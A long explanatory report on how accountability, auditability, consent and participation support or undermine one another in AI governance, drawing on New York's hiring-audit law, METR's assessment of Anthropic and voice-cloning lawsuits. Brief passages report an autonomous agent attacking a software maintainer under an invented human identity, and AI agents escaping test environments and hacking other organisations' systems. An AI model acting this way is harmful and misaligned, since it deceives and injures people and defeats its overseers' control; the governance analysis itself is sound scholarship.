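# Accountability, consent, auditability and equal participation as goals for AI systems: how they support and obstruct one another

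## The four goals and the ways one can secure or undermine another

Laws, standards and ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence set goals for AI systems and for the organisations that build and run them. Four of these goals concern the power such an organisation has over other people. Accountability means that the organisation must explain its conduct to someone entitled to question it, judge it and impose consequences. Auditability means that an independent examiner has the records and access needed to check the system against stated standards. Consent means that the people the organisation deals with have given permission, knowing what they agree to and free to refuse. Equal participation means that the people a decision affects have an equal say in making it.

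Official documents often present these goals together. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, for example, treated auditability as part of accountability in its 2019 guidelines (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Auditability does support accountability, because records help whoever has to judge what was done. Other links are weaker, and sometimes one goal undermines another. When a customer asks a company to explain itself, for instance, the company can produce a signed consent form instead.

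*Operationalizing Responsible AI* (2026), edited by Daniele Quercia and Marios Constantinides for Cambridge University Press, has separate chapters on three of the four goals: accountability, consent and auditability. Each chapter discusses whether its goal conflicts with other principles of responsible AI. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) says that accountability generally does not conflict with them, except that disclosing information for the sake of accountability can compromise safety, privacy or intellectual property. Verma and colleagues see a tension between the openness that audits rely on and the protection of security and trade secrets. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) say that problems with consent also affect fairness, transparency, accountability and autonomy.

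Equal participation comes from democratic theory and is not among the volume's eight themes. It belongs beside the other three goals because each of them depends on decisions that participation could settle: which standards auditors and forums apply, and what terms people are asked to consent to.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the goals. A bank trains a model on past customers' repayment records, uses it to score new loan applications, and refuses applicants who score below a threshold.

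### Accountability

Much of the writing on AI takes its definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being the person or body to whom the actor owes an explanation. The relationship has three parts:

1. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and where something has gone wrong this usually includes a justification.
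2. The forum can question the actor, both on whether the information is adequate and on whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Kun divides accountability into the same three parts, calling them information, discussion and sanction. For the third part, Bovens requires only the possibility of consequences, and he prefers "consequences" to "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. The consequences may also come from another body, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Kun writes that there is no accountability without sanction, but counts even the publication of an audit's results as a sanction, so the two differ little in practice.

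Kun's historical example is Clause 61 of Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the powers of the king of England. Under the clause, which The Magna Carta Project translates in full, the barons choose twenty-five of their number. If someone shows four of the twenty-five that the king or one of his officers has committed an offence, those four go to the king, set out the offence and demand redress. If he does not give it within forty days, the twenty-five may seize his castles, lands and possessions until they judge that he has put the matter right, but they must not harm him, his queen or his children.

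Information and sanction are easy to find here. There is little discussion, because the barons make their demand and then wait, and Kun infers the king's explanation from a text that doesn't state it. The clause also shows how far accountability can go without the other goals. Only barons choose the forum, and the king orders anyone in the land who is unwilling to swear obedience to the twenty-five to swear it anyway.

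Bovens excludes publishing information, consultation and participation from the definition of accountability. Publishing information is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what is published. Consultation and participation feed views into a decision before it is made, whereas an actor gives account afterwards. The line can blur, since an official who expects hard questions about a policy may change it beforehand. Still, a bank that has invited borrowers to comment on its lending criteria has not yet answered to anyone for refusing a loan.

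Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between forensic and agent accountability. Forensic accountability means answering for a wrong, such as keeping the neighbours awake, by standards of law and decency that hold whether or not anyone signed a contract. Agent accountability means answering to whoever delegated the work, on agreed terms, as an employee answers to an employer. The bank's directors, who handed lending decisions to the model, will ask whether defaults stayed below target, while a refused applicant will ask whether the refusal was discriminatory. The bank could satisfy its directors and still have no answer for the applicant. Political theorists draw a similar contrast between two rival models, a delegation model in which power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with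 power and a participation model in which they answer to those their actions affect.

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) note in *Accountability in artificial intelligence* that one party can delegate a task and another can judge how well it is done. For example, shareholders may entrust a bank with their money while a regulator examines its lending.

People also use "accountable" as praise for a firm that welcomes scrutiny and admits its failures. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes this virtue from the mechanism by which a forum holds an actor to account. A bank may have the virtue even if nobody has the power to fine it. The mechanism is more useful for comparing goals because one can check whether each of its parts is present.

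### Auditability

Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards fixed in advance. Auditability means having the documentation, traceable data, system logs and access to them that make such an evaluation possible. It is a property of the organisation as much as of the software. A bank that keeps immaculate logs can be auditable even if no one ever audits it.

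People often confuse auditability with transparency and explainability. A system is transparent when information about its design, data and use is available, and explainable when humans can understand how it reaches its results. If the bank publishes a long description of its model, that provides transparency, but outsiders may have no way to check whether the description is true. The bank could also tell each applicant which factor weighed most against them, but this explanation would not reveal whether the model treats two neighbourhoods alike. A model that nobody can explain may still be auditable, because an examiner can submit pairs of applications that differ in one trait and compare the scores. Kun traces this method to older studies of discrimination, in which matched testers approached the same landlord.

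How auditable a system is depends on the question being asked. Verma and colleagues cite COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as a failure of auditability because its maker keeps the formula secret. Yet journalists at ProPublica audited it in 2016 by comparing its scores with outcomes. They found that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Outsiders could measure this disparity without being able to inspect the formula that produced it.

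### Consent

Pistilli and Trevelin take their account of valid consent from medical ethics. The person consenting must have adequate information, choose voluntarily, and have the capacity to decide. Under the GDPR, the European data protection law, consent requires a clear affirmative act that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", a separate agreement for each purpose, and the option to withdraw at any time. A ticked box may therefore not be valid consent. For example, if every bank in the country requires the same scoring model, an applicant who needs a mortgage has little freedom to refuse it.

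Valid consent can permit others to do what they would otherwise have to refrain from doing, and it can create obligations between the parties. An applicant who lets a bank read her account history makes permissible what would have been an intrusion. If she agreed on the understanding that the bank would use the history only for this loan, the bank is obliged to use it only for that. She can later withdraw her permission to read the account, but she cannot withdraw from the debt she took on by signing the loan agreement. The distinction between permissions and obligations matters for accountability because she can hold the bank to its obligations, but the bank can cite her permission when she complains.

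Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that people can often give valid consent to AI systems. People cannot foresee what a model will infer or generate from their data, and withdrawing consent does little once a model has been trained on the data. They also describe a trap in which consent reduces people's later freedom. In one of their examples, people agree to share their financial histories with lenders, and the resulting risk profiles then restrict their access to credit, housing or work. The objection about foresight is strongest for generative systems, whose possible outputs have no limit. It is weaker for a bank with a single-purpose scoring model, which can say fairly exactly what it will do with the data, but the bank's customers can still fall into the same trap.

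### Equal participation

Forms of participation differ considerably in how much power they give people. If the bank surveys its borrowers about the lending criteria and then decides as it likes, it has consulted them. If it gives borrowers two seats on the committee that sets the criteria, some of them have a say. Borrowers have an equal say only when each affected person's voice carries the same weight in the decision, for instance through one vote each.

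Planners commonly use the ladder that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 to rank forms of participation by how much power citizens get. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI governance. It places user surveys, one-off consultations and published transparency reports on the tokenistic middle rungs unless they come with an enforceable right of influence. Governments have mostly stayed near that level. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared how the United States, Colombia and Australia engaged the public on AI policy, using a similar scale that runs from informing people to empowering them. All three informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but did little to involve or empower it.

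*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) sets a more demanding test, which counts influence as participation only if it is documented and can be linked to a change in an AI system or its governance. This test would expose a consultation that changed nothing, but it would not establish equality. Ten hand-picked borrowers with a veto over the loan model would rank high on Arnstein's ladder and leave a complete record of their influence, while every other borrower would have no say. Equality also depends on who counts as affected, and so on whether people who never applied because they expected a refusal get a vote.

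### Five relations between goals

Saying that one of these goals serves another may mean several things. The loan model illustrates each of them, as well as how one goal can undermine another.

- One goal may be a necessary condition of another. If the bank keeps no record of its refusals and lets nobody test the model, a regulator has nothing on which to judge its lending.
- It may make another goal easier to reach. Borrowers who helped to set the lending criteria know what to ask when the bank departs from them.
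- It may supply evidence about another goal. An audit of the online application finds that most customers accepted the terms within two seconds, which suggests that their consent was not informed.
- People may accept it in place of another goal. A customer complains of discrimination, the bank produces her signature, and the complaints office closes the file.
- It may damage another goal. Customers use their right to withhold their ethnicity, and the auditor can no longer compare refusal rates between groups.

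Imagining that one goal is absent shows whether it is necessary for another or only helps it. If the regulator could still judge the bank without the records, only more slowly and at greater cost, the records were helpful but not necessary. It is also easy to mistake a necessary condition for a sufficient one. Verma and colleagues write that auditability "ensures" that those who build and run AI can be held accountable, but the records, logs and access in their definition don't give anyone the power to impose a consequence.

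Two goals can be related in more than one way. Kun lists auditability among the things that support accountability, but also cites a warning from Abeba Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", in which powerful interests use audits to appear accountable when they are not. The same audit report could support accountability or only give the appearance of it, depending on whether anyone with authority over the bank reads it and acts.

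### Three kinds of conflict

The damage one goal does to another may be unavoidable, or people may just find it convenient to regard it as unavoidable. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) use "tension" for any conflict in which it appears necessary to give up one value to realise another. They argue that some tensions are strict trade-offs, while many arise from current technological or social constraints. Their longer report of the same year, the Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI*, sorts tensions into three kinds and suggests a different response to each.

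In a true dilemma, actions that further one value undermine the other. The report's example is Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. The bank would face a dilemma if it promised both that a majority vote of borrowers would decide for everyone whether to use the model and that each borrower would have a right to refuse it. It could not keep both promises, so somebody would have to choose between them. The report recommends making such choices through inclusive public deliberation. It cautions against leaving them to cost-benefit analysis, because the numbers can hide disputed value judgements.

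A dilemma in practice arises when people cannot yet meet two goals together, or lack the time and money to do so. The standard example is accuracy and transparency. The most accurate models tend to be complex and hard to understand, but researchers are developing methods that reduce this conflict. At the bank, an auditor may need to read individual files to test for discrimination, although the customers never agreed to that. A method of testing for discrimination without exposing the files would remove the conflict. Until one is available, the bank can use the model now and sacrifice part of one goal, hold off and pay for research, or do some of both.

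A dilemma is false when there is already a way to meet one goal without sacrificing the other. For example, a bank might claim that customer confidentiality rules out any outside audit, even though its customers have agreed to independent checks and the auditor could work on the bank's premises under a duty of secrecy.

Whether a dilemma is practical or false can depend on the deadline, because the report counts delay as one of the options that can make a dilemma false. A bank that must launch in March faces a practical dilemma that it might not face if it could wait until the autumn, and usually the bank set the date itself. The report also notes that all three kinds of dilemma can occur together in a single case, since the people involved hold different values.

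This sorting applies to conflicts that someone has noticed. It helps less when people accept one goal in place of another, because then nobody reports a conflict. The bank that has the customer's signature on file sees no conflict between consent and accountability, and neither does the complaints office that closed the case.

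## How an audit leads to accountability, and where it fails to

An audit makes a company accountable only if several steps all happen. An auditor must get access to a system, find a problem and report it to a forum. The forum must judge the finding and impose a consequence, and the company must change the system. Different people usually control these steps, so even an excellent audit can lead to no consequence or change.

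Kun draws nearly the same sequence as a Markov chain, a diagram in which each move from one state to the next has some probability. He doesn't estimate the probabilities, but a long chain can fail often even when each step is likely to succeed. If each of the six steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, an audit would end in a repair only about half the time (0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53). Kun's diagram also has loops, because a dissatisfied forum can ask for more information, and shortcuts, because a company may repair its system as soon as somebody asks an awkward question about it.

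### What each step needs

An audit can begin only if someone knows the system exists and the auditor has either a legal right to examine it or the owner's permission. Kun describes how the Houston school district used a vendor's secret algorithm to rate teachers and decide dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how it calculated the ratings. About a decade after the district introduced the algorithm, the teachers won in court, and the district then stopped using it.

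An auditor can turn a measurement into a finding only by comparing it with a standard. In 2020 Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for employers. Kun presents the audit as a success. Pymetrics had promised to follow the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that employers should hire from every group at a rate at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The auditors could therefore check, for example, whether pymetrics tested for this correctly and whether human error or sabotage could defeat the test. They concluded that pymetrics passed. If the company had promised only to be "fair", the auditors would have had to choose a standard themselves, and the company could have rejected it.

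The findings then have to reach the forum. Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders. The pymetrics auditors were free to publish but had agreed to first give the company 30 days to deal with any negative findings. Such a delay protects the company's reputation, but it also gets some faults fixed sooner.

The forum needs the competence to judge what it reads, and it needs someone to question. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements make accountability unachievable however good the auditing is. It examines OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An OpenClaw agent launched an online attack on the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the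 person running it. An auditor could have reconstructed every step the agent took and still had no one to send the report to. The paper allows that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. For example, a rule requiring people to register their agents under their own names would give the forum someone to question.

For pymetrics, the only sanction was the announcement of the results. Bad publicity can hurt a company that sells fair hiring software to employers who could buy it elsewhere, but it would do less harm to a company without competitors. The British data protection regulator imposed a heavier sanction when it fined TikTok for misusing children's data, a case Kun cites from a review of AI audits by Birhane and colleagues. A company may still leave its system unchanged if paying a fine costs less than fixing it, so Kun treats updating the system as a separate step.

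### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to employers who use automated tools to screen job candidates or assess employees for promotion. They must notify candidates that they use such a tool, have an independent auditor examine it every year, and post the results on their websites.

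The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.7, keep using the tool and still comply. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to audit the tool, post the results or notify candidates, while discrimination falls under other laws. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has most of the authority over hiring discrimination, but it would not normally see how a private employer's tool performs.

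Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit.

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. The documents were also rare among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, with 14 reports and 12 notices.

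Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law, because outsiders cannot tell why a report is missing. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. But a later search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024, and these covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

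The results that employers did post look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, violate that rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad ratio has a financial reason to withhold it. A year of maximum fines for a single violation comes to $547,500, whereas publishing the ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected candidate bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

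The first step was difficult too. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the law's first two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. Hoodline (2026) reports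 that the department received just two complaints in those two years. The department had also found only one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

This comparison separates auditability from enforcement better than the students' search does. Both offices read the same public documents, so the department did not need more access to find the remaining problems. It had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

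The department has since promised better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a particular interest in algorithmic decisions. More inspections will probably catch more employers who failed to post a required audit. But the law will still set no score that a tool must reach to pass, and an employer can still avoid the law by reducing the tool's formal weight in its decisions.

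### Answering to the public through an auditor

Job seekers were supposed to read the New York audits and decide where to apply. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) calls this kind of arrangement direct public accountability, in which an organisation gives information to the public and the public itself judges it. In indirect public accountability, an auditor examines confidential material on the public's behalf. The auditor must have a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers. Someone else, such as a court, may have the power to punish.

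Loi and Spielkamp model indirect accountability on the auditing of company accounts. The law requires an audit, a private firm carries it out, and an oversight body supervises the firm. The public exercises control indirectly, through the legislators who wrote these rules. Loi and Spielkamp therefore insist that auditors must also answer to the public, because otherwise the public has only exchanged one organisation it cannot question for another. They examined 16 guidelines on public-sector AI and found little recognition that direct and indirect accountability depend on different rights.

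A 2026 assessment of the AI developer Anthropic shows how much the indirect kind can achieve without a legal basis. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks conducting about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

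The public received the estimate without a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed this evidence, saying that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

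This falls well short of direct accountability, because a reader who doubts the estimate cannot check it. But METR could review Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models using a private version that the public could not see. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two, and called a figure above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold.

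Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it observed in current models. The timing suggests the review may have had some influence, but doesn't prove it.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, since publishing a document that explains how to speed up AI research could worsen the risk that the assessment was meant to measure. Indirect accountability suits this situation because someone can check the evidence without releasing it. But METR's access depended on an agreement with the company it was assessing. METR could not fine Anthropic or order it to change anything, and no oversight body supervises METR as one would supervise a financial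 auditor. In Loi and Spielkamp's terms, this resembles a private company's voluntary audit, where the main sanction is damage to the company's reputation. They argue that such an audit produces accountability only if the company's reputation reflects how well it controls its operations. Heavy redaction makes it harder for the public to judge how well Anthropic does this.

### Outside audits of frontier developers in December 2026

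Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

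The order of the two deadlines is awkward because an audit needs a standard, and an auditor who starts in early January will have little to test a company against except the company's own policies. The larger gap concerns the forum, because the White House can embarrass a company that misses the deadline, but a voluntary commitment carries no fine of its own. Hiring an auditor also doesn't settle who will read an unfavourable report or what that reader can do about it. If a company publicly claimed to have passed an audit it had failed, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the claim as deceptive, but that would punish the false statement without addressing the unsafe system.

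In the European Union the forum is the European Commission, which since August 2, 2026 has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting access may be the stronger sanction, because even a company rich enough to absorb the fine would lose its EU sales of a model kept off the market.

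The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption puts such testing out of the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission could lack the right to examine these incidents despite its ample power to punish.

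### Power's argument that auditing comforts more than it checks

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, raised a more general doubt about audits in *The Audit Society* (1997), arguing that auditing changes the organisations it examines. Verma and colleagues quote him as calling an audit "an active process of making things auditable".

Power argues that because auditors cannot watch most of what a large organisation does, they examine its internal controls, the procedures by which it is supposed to check itself. Managers respond by producing procedures, records and targets that an auditor can inspect. Sometimes this material has little to do with the real work, so the audit examines only paperwork. In other cases, employees direct their work towards whatever the auditor measures. Either way, the auditor can issue a favourable report. Outsiders who feel reassured stop asking questions,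 and after a scandal they typically demand more auditing.

The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are open to this criticism. A developer could have an approved procedure for reviewing dangerous capabilities and a signed record of every review, even if its reviewers missed the dangers. The New York impact ratios are open to the second version of the problem, since an employer can work to keep a ratio above 0.8 without checking whether the tool picks good candidates.

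Empty audits often result from bad incentives, which governments can change. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The New York law and the White House accord both leave it to companies to hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

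Making an organisation auditable can also improve it. Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to change hiring by forcing employers to measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but not elsewhere, and nobody knows whether the recruiters who replaced the software discriminate less.

The Gujarat result applies only partly to AI. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions and show that the first inspector was wrong. Auditors can similarly recalculate an impact ratio if they have the data, but they have no comparable way to test whether a developer's safety procedures would contain a more capable model. Power's doubts therefore apply most strongly to audits of internal controls, the kind the accord's standards will cover.

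### Strict liability as an alternative to auditing

If audits are so unreliable, lawmakers might instead use strict liability, under which a firm must pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been negligent himself. The court did not need to examine how carefully he had acted, which it would have to do in an ordinary negligence case.

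The same rule could apply to a delivery robot that knocks down a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have to show that the robot hit her and what the injury cost, and the operator would pay even if nobody could explain the robot's behaviour. This compensates the victim and gives a reason to prevent accidents to the operator, who is likely to know the system better than any auditor. It may also lead the operator to send out fewer robots. A negligence rule is less likely to have that effect, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), because courts usually consider whether a firm took enough care, not whether it should have done less of the activity.

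So an outside party can impose a sanction even if the system can't be audited. But strict liability supplies only part of accountability as Bovens defines it, because the operator doesn't have to explain or justify anything and can treat the payments as a cost of doing business. The pedestrian gets her money without learning whether the robot failed to detect her or its designers had accepted a certain number of collisions. Somebody would have to examine the system to give her an answer she could check.

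A legal claim can also depend on evidence about the system. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault. A claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. An outsider may be unable to prove this for complex software, so courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A manufacturer that has kept good records can answer such an order. Discrimination alone is not a ground for compensation under the directive, so a candidate rejected by a biased tool would need another law. She would first have to discover the bias, which appears only when someone compares the results of many candidates, as Local Law 144 requires auditors to do.

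Finally, liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. If an AI system could cause a trillion dollars of damage and its developer is worth fifty billion, the developer has no more financial reason to prevent that disaster than one that would cause fifty billion in damage. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer would want to inspect the system before covering it. A regulator that wants to prevent such a disaster also has to examine the system before there is a victim to bring a claim.

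## Consent as a ground of accountability and as a release from it

Regulators and courts need standards for judging a company, and one source is the company's agreement with the people whose data it uses. As in the case of the bank's loan applicant, people can hold the company to this agreement, but the company can also cite their permission when they complain.

Suppose a voice actor lets an audio publisher train a speech model on her recordings so that the model can narrate audiobooks. Her licence names a recipient (the publisher), a purpose (audiobooks) and a time limit (five years). Two years later she hears her voice in an election advertisement, endorsing a politician she dislikes. She can point to the publisher's promise to use the recordings for audiobooks, so she doesn't have to persuade a court that imitating voices is wrong in general.

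The same licence defeats other complaints. If the model narrates a bad thriller, or takes over work the publisher used to pay her for, the publisher can reply that she agreed. The legal maxim is *volenti non fit injuria*, or "no wrong is done to the willing". Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, explains it by saying that explicit consent overrides ordinary prohibitions, which is how borrowing differs from stealing.

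The wording of the licence determines how far it holds the publisher accountable and how far it releases the publisher from accountability. If she had agreed to "audiobooks and any other purpose", the licence would have covered the advertisement, and the publisher could have answered her by pointing to her signature. A broad permission is hard to breach, and it also shifts blame onto the person who gave it, because people ask why she signed such a clause rather than why the publisher wanted it.

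Legislators sometimes limit the claims that people can sign away. Under English law, for example, a business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

### Who owes the actor an explanation

A similar case has reached the courts. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York voice actors, made recordings in 2019 and 2020 for clients they met on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Lehrman v Lovo Inc* (2025), the clients turned out to be employees of the AI company Lovo and had told the actors that the recordings were only for internal and academic research. The actors allege that Lovo then trained a voice generator on the recordings and sold clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

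In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the voice actors' copyright and trademark claims but let their contract claim proceed. A few informal Fiverr messages about the purpose of the work gave the court a standard for judging Lovo's conduct. *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that these messages supported the allegation that Lovo had gone beyond what the actors agreed to.

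In the audiobook example, more companies are involved, and the actor's agreement binds only one of them:

1. **Recording.** The publisher owes the actor an explanation of what the model will do before she signs. Afterwards it has to answer to her for keeping to the licence.
2. **Training.** The publisher hires a developer to build the model. The developer answers to the publisher under their contract, and perhaps to a data protection authority, but it has promised the actor nothing. If it keeps the voice for its own products, the publisher has to explain to her why it handed over the recordings without passing on the audiobook limit.
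3. **Deployment.** Another company buys the voice and offers it to its own customers. It owes the actor an explanation of where it got the right to do so. It owes its customers one too, since they may have paid for a voice it could not lawfully sell. Lovo allegedly promised its paying customers full commercial rights, including for advertising and audiobooks, as Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, notes.
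4. **Use.** The campaign that made the advertisement owes the actor an explanation if the law protects her voice against strangers. It also owes one to voters who believed that she had endorsed the candidate.

The further a company is from the original licence, the more the actor has to rely on duties under general law. In the Lovo case, the federal court for the Southern District of New York (2025) held that people can sue over the misappropriation of a voice under the state's Civil Rights Law, which doesn't require a contract. Book narrators have also sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI. By August 2026, both companies had asked judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

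One person's consent may also not resolve another person's complaint. David Greene, a former host at the American broadcaster NPR, is suing Google over a voice in its NotebookLM software that he says imitates his own. Google says it hired a professional actor for the voice. A California judge let the case go ahead in October 2026 (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

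Even a good legal claim can stall if the defendant goes bankrupt. Lovo filed for liquidation in 2026, estimating its assets at $245,224, and the judge paused the voice actors' lawsuit against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Scope, temporality and the autonomy trap

Pistilli and Trevelin raise three problems with consent to AI. One, the scope problem, is that people cannot foresee what a generative model will do with their data, and often don't know that anyone is using it. Clearview AI, for example, built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs on social media and other websites without telling the people in them.

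They illustrate the scope problem with a voice actor who permits audiobook narration, after which a model of her voice could deliver hate speech or financial advice. The example is weak because permission limited to audiobooks excludes those uses, whether or not she foresaw them. Her difficulty is that whoever holds the model later may ignore the limit. The scope problem applies better to the narration she did permit, since she agreed to it without knowing which books it would include.

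The temporality problem is that people cannot effectively withdraw consent once a developer has trained a model on their data. Developers also keep modifying the model, and its outputs spread and may train other models. Researchers have proposed "machine unlearning" methods to help. One of them, SISA, divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that to delete someone's data a developer retrains only the model that used it. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that this is still demanding at scale and cannot recall outputs already distributed. The actor's threat to withdraw therefore loses much of its force once the publisher has its model. A publisher could, however, delete a clone built from her voice alone more easily than it could remove the influence of her recordings from a model trained on thousands of speakers.

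The autonomy trap is that a free choice can reduce a person's later freedom. Even if the actor gave fully informed consent, her synthetic voice may compete with her for work, and listeners may attribute to her things she never said.

Pistilli and Trevelin also describe a "responsibility diffusion" that makes it harder to identify who should be held accountable. When thousands of recordings go into a model, a harmful output is hard to trace to any one of them. The company that obtained consent may not be the one that trains or deploys the model. Systems also change after the people who made the original promises have moved on. In one of their examples, users of voice assistants agreed to recordings that were supposed to improve the service, and learned years later that contractors were listening to the recordings, including private conversations recorded by accident.

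Some of this diffusion results from choices. The publisher could have required the developer to accept the audiobook limit and impose it on every later buyer. Legislators could require anyone who sells a synthetic voice to hold evidence of the speaker's permission. The actor could then ask any company in the chain for that evidence without first working out which of them broke the agreement.

### Whether people can manage their own privacy

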